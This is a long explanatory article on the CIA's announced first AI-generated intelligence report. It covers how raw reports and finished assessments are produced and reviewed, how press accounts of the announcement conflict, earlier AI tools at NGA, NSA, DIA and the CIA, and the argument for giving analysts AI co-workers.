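# The CIA's First AI-Written Intelligence Report

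## What a CIA intelligence report is and how people write one

On April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency had used artificial intelligence to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also said the CIA would build AI co-workers, assistants that help with drafting and checking, into its analysts' software.

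The report is secret, and the CIA uses the phrase "intelligence report" for two quite different documents. One passes on what a source said, and the other is an assessment for the president of what is probably going on and what may happen next. Software that writes the first kind is doing something like a clerk's job, though a delicate one, while writing the second is a good part of an analyst's job.

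### Collectors and analysts

The CIA provides national security intelligence to senior US policymakers but does not make policy. The CIA's *Organization* page lists five directorates, whose officers work together in eleven mission centers, each focused on a region or a problem such as counterterrorism.

The Directorate of Operations collects intelligence from human sources, mostly abroad, and also handles counterintelligence and covert action. In a public profile of the directorate, the CIA (2024) explains that it still needs spies because a satellite can show the size of an army but is poorly suited to showing what a government means to do with it. Case officers recruit the sources. Collection management officers work out what information to seek, what to ask, and what to do with the answers. A recruiting brochure, CIA's *Careers in the Directorate of Operations (DO)* (2025), adds that these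 officers evaluate incoming intelligence and make sure it reaches readers accurately without exposing the source.

The Directorate of Analysis interprets this material. Its officers draw on sources from secret reporting to public data, as CIA's *Insights with Impact* (2024) describes, and write for the president, cabinet officials and military commanders. On the CIA podcast *The Langley Files*, Linda Weissgold, who then ran the directorate, compared the work to a jigsaw puzzle with missing pieces, pieces from another puzzle and no picture on the box. An analyst has to explain what is happening, why it is happening and what follows from it.

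### Raw reports and finished assessments

A raw intelligence report passes on what a source or sensor supplied, with little or no judgment about what it means. A finished assessment weighs all the available sources and tells policymakers what they add up to. Suppose that a country called Arland starts clearing ships out of one of its harbors. Both of the following texts are invented. The raw intelligence report might read:

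> A port employee, whose earlier information has mostly proved accurate, attended a staff meeting on May 3. The port director told staff to clear berths 4 to 6 of commercial ships by May 10 and gave no reason. The employee later heard from a colleague that the army wanted the berths.

A finished assessment a week later might read:

> Arland is probably preparing to ship an armored brigade to its spring exercise, not to attack its neighbor. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Accounts from two port employees, satellite images of tanks on rail cars and a public notice to shipping all fit a large loading operation. We have seen no field hospitals or extra ammunition, which an attack would require, but Arland may be hiding them. If they appear, US citizens in the region would have perhaps ten days to leave.

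The raw report contains only information from the employee, and it distinguishes what the employee witnessed from what a colleague passed along. The assessment opens with the analysts' own judgment, which no source stated. Policymakers want that judgment most, but it can also be badly wrong.

A real case shows how the layers stack up. In 2025 CIA Director John Ratcliffe ordered a review of the assessment that US intelligence agencies wrote in December 2016 on Russian interference in that year's presidential election. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) counts 173 reports from the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI among the assessment's sources, plus 74 citations of open material. Its most disputed conclusion, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, leaned on a single CIA report. The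 placement of one clause in that report left its meaning unclear; a senior operations officer remarked that "five people read it five ways." The reviewers had to go back to the underlying source material to confirm that the report had represented it accurately. (Ratcliffe is a Trump appointee and the disputed conclusion concerned Trump, so the review's criticisms of individuals call for some caution. It is still a detailed public account of how such papers normally come about.)

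An AI-written raw report would matter because whoever drafts one decides where the clauses go, and any ambiguity carries into every assessment that cites it. But the drafter of a raw report can check the text against a record of what the source said, while there is no such record for a judgment that begins "Arland is probably preparing."

The CIA's use of the word "report" does not show which kind Ellis meant. In a press release two months before his speech, the CIA (2026) referred to "finished CIA analytic reports." But an older CIA memo to analysts and their managers lists writing and disseminating reports separately from delivering "finished intelligence analysis."

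### How a finished assessment reaches the president

A CIA intelligence report starts with a question, either because policymakers ask for something or because an analyst sees something coming that they will need to know about. Becky Root spent about 15 years at the CIA and often wrote for the President's Daily Brief, the secret collection of short articles that the president receives each day. In *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, she calls this starting point the key intelligence question and says it frames the whole piece. The analyst's supervisor can stop the piece at this stage. Petersen, drawing on more than 30 years at the agency, writes in *Making the Analytic Review Process Work* (2005) that the supervisor should first ask why any busy official should spend a minute on the piece, and that being interesting is not reason enough.

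Next the analyst searches raw reports, earlier assessments and public material. There is usually more than the analyst has time to read, and Root advises setting a cut-off after which no new information goes in. Analysts can search only what they are cleared to see, and whoever controls access to a sensitive report can stall or bias an assessment. In July 2016 the CIA collected the crucial report on Putin, but John Brennan, then the director, tightly restricted access to it, and the agency did not circulate it in its regular numbered reporting until the week of December 19. Most contributors from other agencies first saw the material at the only in-person meeting to review the draft.

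The analyst then writes a draft. An article for the President's Daily Brief typically runs to one page. CIA publications officer Christine Sweeney said in an online interview that other products range from one page to 250, though most are under 20 (Booth, 2019, *#ACESChat Recap with Christine Sweeney*). The conclusion goes first. A longer assessment opens with its main conclusions, called the key judgments, which may be all that a hurried reader takes away.

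Analysts attach a level of confidence to such judgments. In the 2016 assessment, "high confidence" generally meant good information from multiple sources, and "moderate confidence" meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration. The first draft had a single finding that Russia aimed to undermine faith in US democracy, damage Hillary Clinton and help Trump. Everyone at the meeting accepted high confidence for the first two aims, but NSA and a few other participants objected to it for the third, so the third became a separate judgment. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in it, and NSA had moderate confidence. The two leaders of the CIA's mission center for Russia then asked Brennan to drop that judgment because they thought it was weakly supported and unnecessary, but it stayed in. A director can include a key judgment even if an analyst declines to write it or a manager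 argues against it.

Every factual statement also needs a source, described exactly. In Petersen's example, a source says that a country is trying to acquire a technology. The analyst may well believe that the country has succeeded, but the text must separate that judgment from what the source said. Analysts also must not write "almost every" report when they mean 60 percent of them. Petersen recalled a paper that mentioned the border between China and Thailand, which do not share one. He gives the author and the supervisor nearly all the responsibility for catching such errors, because more senior managers are unlikely to notice them. The supervisor can send the draft back until the sourcing is right.

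Petersen wanted two more levels of review above the supervisor. A middle manager examines the basis of the piece, especially its unstated assumptions. In the 1970s, CIA analysts assumed that the Shah of Iran was strong and his opponents were weak and divided. Before the 2003 Iraq war, they assumed that Saddam Hussein would never let his chemical and biological stockpiles decay. Petersen writes that in both cases the assumption led analysts to treat behavior that was consistent with a theory as confirmation of it. A senior manager who isn't an expert then reads the piece as a policymaker would and asks the "dumb questions." Petersen's first principle is that finished intelligence is "a corporate product, not a personal one," so the reviewers have the final say, even when the author disagrees. There may be more rounds of review than levels, and Root describes articles that went through more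 than five rounds.

Publications officers also edit the text. Besides correcting punctuation, they question poorly supported judgments and words that carry an opinion, such as "regime" for a friendly government or "should" where the analyst meant "could." Sweeney said analysts generally accept these changes. An editor who thinks someone is deliberately pushing a policy cannot simply stop the paper, but can go to the CIA's ombudsman for objectivity.

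When an assessment speaks for several agencies, they review it line by line. The National Intelligence Council normally controls the drafting assignments, coordination and review of such papers, and the work can take months. In 2016 the main authors had less than a week to write and less than two days to coordinate. An agency that disagrees can record a different level of confidence, as the NSA did, or threaten to withdraw. FBI leaders would take part only if the assessment included the Steele dossier, a collection of unsubstantiated claims about Trump and Russia. They got a two-page summary of it into an annex, although the authors and senior CIA managers objected. The CIA can also publish alone. Its 2025 review carries a notice that it gives a CIA perspective and that no other agency coordinated on it.

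On the morning of delivery, the people who wrote the articles in the President's Daily Brief explain them to the briefers, who take them to the president and other readers. Weissgold once briefed George W. Bush six days a week, getting up just after midnight to prepare. Bush used to ask why agencies that had all seen the same information reached different conclusions. Usually, she said, their analysts had given different weight to particular sources or to historical precedent. A briefer has to be able to explain such differences, and Weissgold did not think a president should accept "the black box just told me so" as an answer.

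After delivery, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the agencies against common analytic standards, set by a rule known as ICD 203. The CIA director can also withdraw a paper years later. In February 2026, after an internal review led by Ellis, Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products from the previous decade.

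A raw intelligence report skips most of this process, and far fewer people handle it before it reaches readers. A case officer writes up what the source said, and a collection management officer evaluates the report, decides who should receive it, and can hold it back.

### What the software does

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word in a passage. They then train it further on examples, ratings and problems with checkable answers so that it follows instructions. To draft from documents, the software places the documents and the instruction in the model's input. The model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until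 the draft is complete.

A model is far more likely to write text that agrees with the documents when they are in its input. But the basic procedure doesn't check a finished sentence against its source. A model might turn the port employee's secondhand remark into "the army has requisitioned the berths," which reads well but which no source said. Specialists call this kind of invention a hallucination. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer and can review their own drafts, which removes many of these errors but not all.

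A model on its own also has no access to last Tuesday's secret cable, which was not in its training text. With retrieval, a program searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model drafts anything. The model can then cite the passages, and a reviewer can check the citations. A report that the search missed is harder to spot than a bad sentence, because the draft contains no trace of it. People also leave things out. The 2016 assessment cited part of one credible report and omitted the part that conflicted with its judgment about Putin. When a person wrote the draft, a reviewer can ask them why they left something out.

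Chat assistants and AI agents can use the same kind of model. With a chat assistant, an analyst supplies five reports on the port, asks for a summary, reads it and decides what to do next. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. If the analyst asks why Arland is clearing its harbor, the agent searches the holdings, opens what it finds, runs further searches based on those results, writes a draft, checks it against the drafting standards and places it in the supervisor's queue. The people who set up the agent decide whether it must stop at any point for someone to review its work.

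## What the CIA announced in April 2026 and what it did not say

Ellis appears to have mentioned the AI-written report only briefly, in a speech that was mostly about competition with China and getting new technology into the CIA faster. Some headlines claimed that no human had helped write the report, but nothing journalists quoted from Ellis supports this. In six published accounts of the announcement, his statement about the report appears only in paraphrase, and the paraphrases conflict.

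### The speech

Ellis spoke at AI+ Intelligence, a one-day conference at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in Washington. The Special Competitive Studies Project organized the conference, and its event page, *AI+ Intelligence*, lists more than 20 speakers, 13 sessions and over 700 attendees. Jeanne Meserve, who hosts a podcast on national security and technology, moderated Ellis's session.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, started the Special Competitive Studies Project in October 2021. It is a bipartisan nonprofit, run by Ylli Bajraktari, that recommends ways to keep the United States competitive as AI changes its security, economy and society. The group wants intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly. Its *Memos to the President* (January 2025) argued that agencies must "revolutionize" how they work. Its agenda page for the summit presents AI as essential because agencies collect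 more than human analysts can process. One speaker, an intelligence officer from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, said that failing to adopt AI was riskier than adopting it.

Ellis had a friendly audience, and some of its members had AI to sell. Executives from several companies that supply the government with data and software also spoke that day. Ellis told industry that the "CIA is open for business" and described new purchasing rules meant to shorten the wait for contracts. A deputy director making that pitch has good reason to mention the agency's first AI-written report but little reason to discuss how many attempts it took.

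China was the other main theme. Ellis said it was nowhere near the United States in technological innovation five or ten years ago, but that this was no longer true. He also talked about the CIA's expanded center for cyber intelligence, said the agency would not let a single company restrict its lawful use of AI, and predicted the AI co-workers. He mentioned the AI-written report along with a count of more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

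### Six descriptions of one report

David DiMolfetta covered the speech for Defense One and photographed Ellis giving it. Politico also covered it, and the blog Simple News Channel reposted Politico's story in full. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted the speech, published a recap titled *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Joseph Raczynski, a technologist who listened to Ellis, wrote up the speech for Legal Tech Monitor. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), published eight days after the speech, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* are short items that show no sign that their writers heard it.

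| Account | Words used for the report | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defense One | AI "used to generate an intelligence report" | Reporter at the speech |
| Politico | "first-ever autonomous intelligence report" | Coverage of the speech |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | "first-ever AI-assisted intelligence report" | Host of the event |
| Legal Tech Monitor | "first-ever intelligence report generated by AI" | Listener's write-up |
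| Semafor | "written without human involvement" | Probably Politico |
| The Decoder | "first fully autonomous intelligence report" | Politico, which it cites |

The claim that AI did everything seems to rest on the word "autonomous" in Politico's story. The Decoder changed it to "fully autonomous" and attributed the phrase to Ellis. Semafor quotes the same sentence about AI co-workers as Politico, but it doesn't quote Ellis on whether humans were involved. Its headline and opening sentence state as fact that no humans were involved, although the item ends by saying only that the report "may be the first" of its kind.

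Politico did not put "autonomous" in quotation marks when describing the report. Ellis used the word elsewhere in the speech, predicting that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner." The reporter may have then applied it to the report, or Ellis may have used it for both. The host posted videos of the summit, but its event page has no transcript.

The word "generate" has better support. DiMolfetta and Raczynski both used it, and the host, which called the report "AI-assisted," also referred to its "generation." All three had direct access to the speech, so Ellis probably said "generated" or something close to it.

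The word covers very different ways of working. In the example of the port employee in Arland, a case officer could paste notes from their meeting into a chat assistant, ask for a draft in the standard format and correct it. An AI agent could instead find the notes in a database, write the report, check the format and leave it for a collection management officer to approve. Or the same agent could send the report to its readers before anyone at the CIA had looked at it. AI generated the report in all three cases, but only the third comes close to matching Semafor's headline, and even there a person met the source, took the notes and set up the software.

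The host's word, "AI-assisted," best fits the case of the officer using a chat assistant. But assistance alone would hardly have been a first in 2026, since Semafor pointed out that the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, were already using AI in 2024. The most likely reading is that software wrote most or all of the text, which is new, and that somebody checked it.

The evidence for the checking is indirect. Ellis told the audience that the planned co-workers "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that humans would make the key decisions, but both remarks were about the future. Three months earlier, two CIA technology officials, Larry Taxson and Israel Soong, spoke at an industry event about the agency's adoption of AI. Soong, the deputy chief AI officer, described plans for an AI governance board and a map of the risks. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for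 people with security clearances, the principle that emerged was to keep a human in the loop "at the most critical nodes," meaning that a person must check or approve the work at those points before it continues. This principle does not require a check at other points, and the officials did not say whether drafting a report counts as critical.

Even the year of the report is uncertain. DiMolfetta's story in Defense One puts it in 2025, together with the 300 projects. A longer version on Government Executive's website says AI "was recently used" to generate it, and Politico and the host also called it recent. A report written in late 2025 would fit every account.

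### A clue about who produced it

Raczynski called the report "a milestone for the Directorate of Operations," a detail missing from the other five accounts. That directorate's officers write raw intelligence reports, so if Raczynski is right, the software probably did not write a finished assessment.

This is worth taking seriously because a writer for a legal technology site would be unlikely to name one of the CIA's directorates unless Ellis had. Ellis also talked about collection elsewhere in the speech, when he said the agency had doubled its foreign intelligence reporting on technology. And a cautious agency would more naturally start with a raw report, which is easier to check.

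But it is one phrase, outside quotation marks, in an enthusiastic write-up that gets other things wrong. Raczynski wrote that technology reporting had doubled, then listed the change in a table as a 200 percent increase, which would mean it had tripled. He also wrote that AI agents were already scanning data for the agency's analysts, but Defense One reported that the co-workers would do that kind of sorting later. He could easily have attributed the report to the wrong directorate, or used "operations" loosely for the CIA's work in general.

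Politico's story points the other way, but only through the order of its material. It opens with the CIA's mission of analyzing the plans and capabilities of foreign nations, then mentions the report, then turns to the AI co-workers that will help draft key judgments. Politico never states that AI wrote a finished assessment, but a reader would naturally conclude that it had. Defense One mentioned the report alongside the number of projects and did not connect it to analysts.

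A raw report is somewhat more likely than a finished assessment. Raczynski's phrase is also weak evidence of where the information came from. Until a reorganization that CIA Director John Ratcliffe described in June 2026, the Directorate of Digital Innovation handled open-source work. A report from the Directorate of Operations would more likely have drawn on secret material, which would make mistakes more dangerous because a careless detail can reveal the source's identity.

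### What remains undisclosed

None of the six accounts answers these questions:

- What was the report about? Ellis talked at length about China and technology, but nobody has linked the report to either.
- What material did the software work from? It could have had one officer's notes, thousands of intercepted files or a set of foreign news articles. Politico's story mentions large datasets and translation among the uses of AI that the CIA tested in 2025, without connecting them to the report.
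- Which model wrote it, and who developed that model?
- How long was it? A model that turns one page of notes into three paragraphs has done much less than one that condenses a thousand documents into ten pages.
- How many drafts did the CIA produce before it had one it was willing to call a report, and how much did people change?
- Who reviewed it, and did they follow the same procedure as for a report written by a person?
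- Who received it, and did they know that AI had written it?
- Did anyone act on it, and did its contents turn out to be true?

Who received the report matters because it may never have left the agency. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, told the same summit that analysts should be free to experiment widely with AI without exposing "unrefined outputs to policymakers," in the words of the host's recap. A test report read only by CIA staff would still count as the first AI-generated report, but it would give little evidence of whether the agency trusts AI to inform a president.

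Secrecy explains some of these gaps better than others. Disclosing the report's subject or the material behind it could expose a source, and naming the model might help an adversary attack the system. An adversary would seem to gain little from learning how many officers checked the report against the original notes, or how many drafts the CIA discarded. The agency has published much more sensitive details about how it wrote its assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, including who objected to which judgment.

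### What CIA officials have said since

Ratcliffe spoke about technology at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on June 30, 2026. The CIA published the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), which does not mention the AI-written report. FedScoop's account of the speech as delivered, *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, does not mention it either. Ratcliffe said that widespread AI adoption was transforming the agency, that the agency had made nearly 400 technology purchases in six months, and that it would take "smart risks" because no risk-free approach existed.

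He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow." Like Ellis's assurance in April, this is a promise about who makes decisions. A person can decide to send a report that software wrote entirely, so readers cannot tell from either promise how much of the April report was human work.

Ellis spoke publicly again on September 8, at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington. He said the CIA was already giving officers advanced AI models and expected to find more uses for them as it combined them with real-world data, MeriTalk reported. That suggests wider use than in April, but MeriTalk's account doesn't mention the AI-written report. *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* (Otto, 2026) covers the same appearance but focuses instead on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, which Ellis credited cyber intelligence with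 helping US special forces carry out.

On December 5 Ratcliffe took questions from the Fox News journalist Bret Baier at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The Associated Press called the interview rare and wide-ranging in a story PBS News ran as *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026). Ratcliffe again compared the most advanced AI models to "digital nuclear weapons," as he had in June, and said that final decisions must stay with people, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *CIA* (2026). As of early December, CIA officials do not appear to have said publicly what the first AI-written report was about or whether AI has written a second one.

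## What intelligence agencies had automated before

At least one US intelligence agency had sent AI-generated products to its readers before the CIA's report. Ten months before Ellis's speech, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images and makes maps, said it was already circulating products that no human had touched. By 2024, CIA software was writing summaries of foreign news for thousands of analysts. Ellis may still have announced a first, but a narrower one than some headlines suggested. How narrow depends on each earlier system's inputs and outputs, what work people still did, and who read the results.

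### Early attempts

The CIA has been interested in this kind of software for more than sixty years. In 1960 its in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published Joseph Becker's *The Computer*, a survey of what computers might do for intelligence. The NSA was then trying out "profiles," lists of words that mattered to a particular analyst. A machine compared incoming information with each list and flagged the matches. The Army was experimenting with automatic abstracts of its information reports. The abstracting programs Becker described counted the words in a text, set aside the common ones and printed the four or five sentences that scored highest on the remaining words. These abstracts could miss the main point, but they contained no invented information because every sentence came from the original.

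The CIA's photo interpreters needed help more urgently. The first successful reconnaissance satellite mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 28 earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined, as O'Connor recounts in *Undercover Algorithm* (2022). Arthur Lundahl, who ran the photo interpreters, already relied on heavy overtime. Within two months of the mission, he asked for equipment that could find specific shapes in photographs.

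From 1963 to 1966 Lundahl's center studied the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples instead of following rules someone had written. It had a grid of 400 light sensors and could learn to tell simple patterns apart, but only if someone first adjusted each image to a standard scale and orientation. Trained interpreters spent much of their time on pictures in which nothing had changed, and John Cain, the center's head of research, had the modest hope that a machine could pick those out. The center then dropped the Perceptron but kept funding other ways to recognize targets.

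In 1983 the intelligence agencies formed an AI Steering Group. In a 1984 memo quoted by The Next Web (2018), the group's chairman listed projects on language processing, image understanding and expert systems, which apply rules written down by human specialists. According to a declassified CIA trip report, the group saw a demonstration of one such system, ANALYST, at the research contractor MITRE. It combined battlefield reports with information about military units to assess a situation. This was closer to an analyst's job than what the Army's abstracts did, but ANALYST was a prototype. *AI Symposium*, a CIA document containing notes for a talk, called for better tools "without making the analysts slaves to the technology."

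Becker's article resurfaced in June 2026, two months after Ellis's speech. Kenneth Malphurs, a member of the CIA's Senior Analytic Service, gave it to an advanced AI model and asked for a version with "AI" in place of "computer" and as few other changes as possible. In *We Have Been Here Before* (2026), Malphurs reports that the passages on training, staffing and people's fear of the machine still made sense. The passage on translation was out of date, since Becker thought smooth machine translation might be many years away and software now does it routinely.

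Malphurs also used the model to help draft the new article, and disclosed this in print. The model quickly produced a usable draft, but the prose sounded more complete and more certain than it should have. Malphurs repeatedly rejected and reworked the wording, and made the final edits by hand. The article is a journal essay, not an intelligence report like the CIA's, but it shows how much human work can go into a text that software drafted.

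### Machine-generated products at NGA

NGA has the best claim to have issued an AI-generated intelligence product before the CIA. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* covers a June 2025 speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, at an event run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the nonprofit that later hosted Ellis. Whitworth said NGA had adopted a template that goes around every AI-generated product, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, which comes from images and other data about places). He said "no human hands" took part in "that particular template and that particular dissemination." The readers included military commanders, the secretary of defense and the president. Whitworth wanted them to know how NGA had made the product so that they could judge the risk and ask questions.

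The main input is imagery, much of it from satellites, and there is far more than people can look at, so computer vision software searches it first. Experienced analysts label objects in existing images, and training adjusts the software's model until it agrees with their labels as often as possible. The model then searches new images and returns detections, which are places where it has probably found an object. Whitworth (2025) said in his keynote at the 2025 GEOINT Symposium that NGA receives millions of detections a day.

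The objects are often tiny, and their owners may be trying to hide them. In a talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth compared the task to that of an airport camera that checks travelers' faces. A face fills about 80 percent of the camera's picture. The objects NGA looks for fill about two hundred-thousandths of a percent of theirs, which in an image of 100 million pixels would be 20 pixels. (He said he had blurred the figure on purpose, and in a 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief he gave one a thousand times larger.)

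A detection typically consists only of a category, a position and a score for how likely the model is to be right. Suppose a satellite passes over the port in Arland. The model might return 14 detections of tanks on rail cars, and an ordinary program could turn them into a line such as "14 probable tanks on rail cars, berth 5, May 12." Every part of that line comes from a fixed list or a number the software calculated. An analyst can check the count against the image. The program cannot add that the army has requisitioned the berths, because it has no category for that.

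A language model has no such list, so it can invent a motive that no source mentioned. It can also separate what the port employee heard firsthand from what a colleague said, which a detection program can't do. A prose report is therefore a step beyond a list of detections, even if no person checks either.

The difference may be smaller in practice than in this example. NGA declined to release an image of the template, and computer vision systems sometimes turn their findings into text. By May 2025 the agency was also starting to train commercial models on its own past reporting. It was testing multimodal models, which handle both images and text, so that people could eventually ask questions about an image in ordinary language.

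The phrase "no human hands" may also be too broad. The template includes a matrix showing whether software analyzed the image or sent out the product. For example, an analyst might count the tanks and software might send the result, or software might count them and an analyst might decide whether to send it. Software also fills in the matrix, using information about each product. Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated," which would be true only of those where software did both jobs.

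He also said that a person may need to double-check the model's work in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. It is hard to tell which products go out unchecked, because he had used those same three terms to sum up NGA's mission in his earlier talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief describes the human involvement in some of them as "minimal," which is probably a safer description than "unchecked."

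Even when nobody looks at the individual product, people have chosen and labeled the images used to train the model. NGA had also begun to accredit models by testing them against a common set of standards before use, and had accredited two by May 2025. When software returns millions of detections a day, testing the model is more practical than having someone check every result. Such testing works because analysts can measure how often a model finds the tanks in images whose contents they already know.

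NGA had also automated much of its mapmaking. It produced 7,500 maps of Latin America in under eight weeks, and Whitworth said its software could produce a usable map in 20 minutes, down from about two months under the old process. Its maritime safety office used other software to sort 1,100 messages a day. Both systems did work that trained staff had done before, but neither wrote intelligence reports.

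### Translation and alerts

The NSA intercepts conversations in languages that few of its analysts understand. The Cipher Brief essay says that the agency's Human Language Technology program automates translation and speaker identification in more than 90 languages. Speaker identification generally compares the features of a voice with those of known voices and returns the most likely match. Analysts use the results to find the small share of millions of intercepts that deserves their attention.

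Machine translation does write new sentences, and a mistranslation can do damage. If an official in Arland says the berths "should be clear" by May 10, a translation that turns this into an order changes what the intercept seems to show. But a linguist can check the translation against the recording. The analysts who read the translation also work inside the agency, and they can ask for a better one before deciding what to report.

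The CIA used similar tools before the recent boom in generative AI. When Linda Weissgold ran its analysis directorate, until 2023, software translated text and alerted analysts at home to events they might need to see. The alerts left out what had happened because that was classified, so analysts had to come in to find out, as Bajak reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024).

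### Summaries and chatbots

Bajak also found an early case of AI-written text in US intelligence work. In 2019, about seven years before Ellis spoke, the contractor Rhombus Power studied Chinese fentanyl trafficking for an operation called Sable Spear, using mostly data from the internet and the dark web. The company used generative AI to give US agencies summaries of the evidence for possible criminal cases, but these were not CIA reports. An official from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides intelligence to the military, coordinated the project.

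In September 2023, Randy Nixon, who ran the CIA's open-source division, confirmed that the agency was building a chatbot for all 18 US intelligence agencies. It would summarize public material and cite its sources, according to Popular Science's *The CIA is building its version of ChatGPT*. This was almost certainly the tool officials later called Osiris.

By May 2024, thousands of analysts were using Osiris. It runs on open-source intelligence, which is information that anyone can access or buy. It writes annotated summaries, and analysts can ask its chatbot about the details. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said it used several models from commercial suppliers, which he would not name.

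Mulchandani told the Associated Press' *Insider Q&A* that the CIA used language models mainly for summarizing, because no analyst could read all the foreign media the agency collects. Analysts then examined the details, and they had to be able to explain "with full certainty" the data they cited and how they reached their conclusions. He compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" whose odd remarks can prompt a new idea. He said the CIA was not looking for computers to do its experts' jobs.

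Analysts therefore read Osiris summaries as research for the reports they write. If three newspapers in Arland mention the closed berths, Osiris can summarize the coverage and link to the articles, which the analyst can then cite. But an analyst could easily copy a paragraph from a summary into a draft, and the CIA would still count the result as the analyst's work. Some AI-written sentences may well have reached policymakers this way before the CIA announced its first AI-written report in April.

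Officials said less about using AI on secret material. Osiris was the only large language model that the CIA had disclosed by May 2024, and Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. Four months later, William Burns, then the CIA's director, and Richard Moore, then the chief of MI6, published *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead* (2024) in the *Financial Times*. They wrote that their services were using generative AI to summarize material, come up with ideas and find important information in large amounts of data, but did not say that it was writing reports.

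The DIA made a more visible move onto secret networks with its chatbot, ChatDIA. The agency introduced it on a small scale in the fall of 2025 and expanded it in December, according to Developments Today's *The DIA is turning an ad hoc AI push into a permanent structure*, which describes it as the first classified generative-AI chatbot on the top-secret network that US intelligence agencies share. Users ask questions, get written answers and decide how to use them. The DIA has moved more slowly with AI agents. Later in 2026, its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, said the DIA would test agents on older data before assigning them particular missions, ExecutiveGov reported.

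The CIA produced its report in 2025 or early 2026. By then at least one other agency, the DIA, could use ChatDIA to draft text on a top-secret network. A DIA officer could have asked it for a first draft of a report before the CIA produced its own. Nobody has said that this happened, but an officer who did it would have had little reason to announce it.

### Which first the record allows

| System | Output | What people did | Readers |
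|---|---|---|---|
| NSA language tools | Translations and likely speakers | Chose what mattered and reported it | Analysts |
| NGA's machine-generated products | Findings from images | Trained the models and checked at least some results | Commanders, up to the president |
| Osiris | Summaries of open sources, with references | Checked the sources and wrote the reports | Analysts in 18 agencies |
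| ChatDIA | Written answers on a top-secret network | Asked the questions and decided what to use | Its users |
| The CIA's AI-generated report | A text the CIA calls an intelligence report | Undisclosed; somebody probably checked it | Undisclosed |

The CIA's report was not the first use of generative AI in intelligence or the first AI-written text that intelligence officers relied on. Semafor suggested that it might be the first produced without human involvement. That was already doubtful, and if Whitworth described NGA's products accurately, it could be true only of prose reports.

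Ellis's own claim, as Government Executive (2026) reported it, was narrower. It did not address what other agencies had done, and none of the earlier systems contradicts it. NGA's products came from another agency and mainly described images, while Osiris wrote for analysts who then wrote the reports themselves. The new step was most likely that the CIA let software write most of a text and then counted it as one of its own intelligence reports.

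## The case for giving every analyst an AI co-worker

In the same speech in which he disclosed the single AI-written report, Ellis announced a plan that would affect nearly everything CIA analysts write. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), the repost of Politico's story, quotes him as promising AI co-workers in "all of the agency's analytic platforms" within "the next couple of years." Semafor gave the timeline as two years, which would mean April 2028, while Defense One said only "coming years."

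### Why the CIA's leaders want it

The CIA collects more than its analysts can read, and nobody knows what the unread material contains. Suppose that 4,000 new items a day mention Arland and the analyst who covers it can read 200. If a language model doesn't pick the 200, a list of keywords or the order of arrival will. No agency can give every item a careful human reader, so the realistic alternative to AI triage is a cruder filter. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, an opinion essay, argues that agencies are now held back by how much they can prioritize, interpret and act on in time, rather than by how much they collect. The NSA has a similar problem. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster."

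CIA leaders also see AI as a race with China. Ellis said China wants to be the dominant AI power by 2030 and is "distilling" American models (training its own models on their outputs), according to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026). Lakshmi Raman, the director of the CIA's AI office, said in 2025 that Chinese models had "closed the quality gap," according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security*. Ratcliffe was more confident this December, saying the United States led in the most powerful models, though Beijing had narrowed the gap in some areas, Enikos reported. If Chinese intelligence can sort its intercepts in an hour and the CIA needs a week, China's leaders will act first. This is a good reason to adopt AI quickly, but it doesn't settle which tasks the CIA should hand over, because China could gain that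 lead by translating and sorting faster, without having software draft any judgments.

Policymakers can also now get answers elsewhere. For most of the CIA's history, they had few other places to ask about a foreign army. Schlickenmaier (2023), in *Agile Analysis*, pointed out that companies selling satellite imagery led the public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* adds that decision-makers now have AI-generated insights on demand. A cabinet secretary with a question about Arland can get a chatbot's answer in a minute, though it won't draw on the CIA's secret sources. If the CIA's careful assessment takes ten days, it may arrive after the secretary has decided, when it is of little use.

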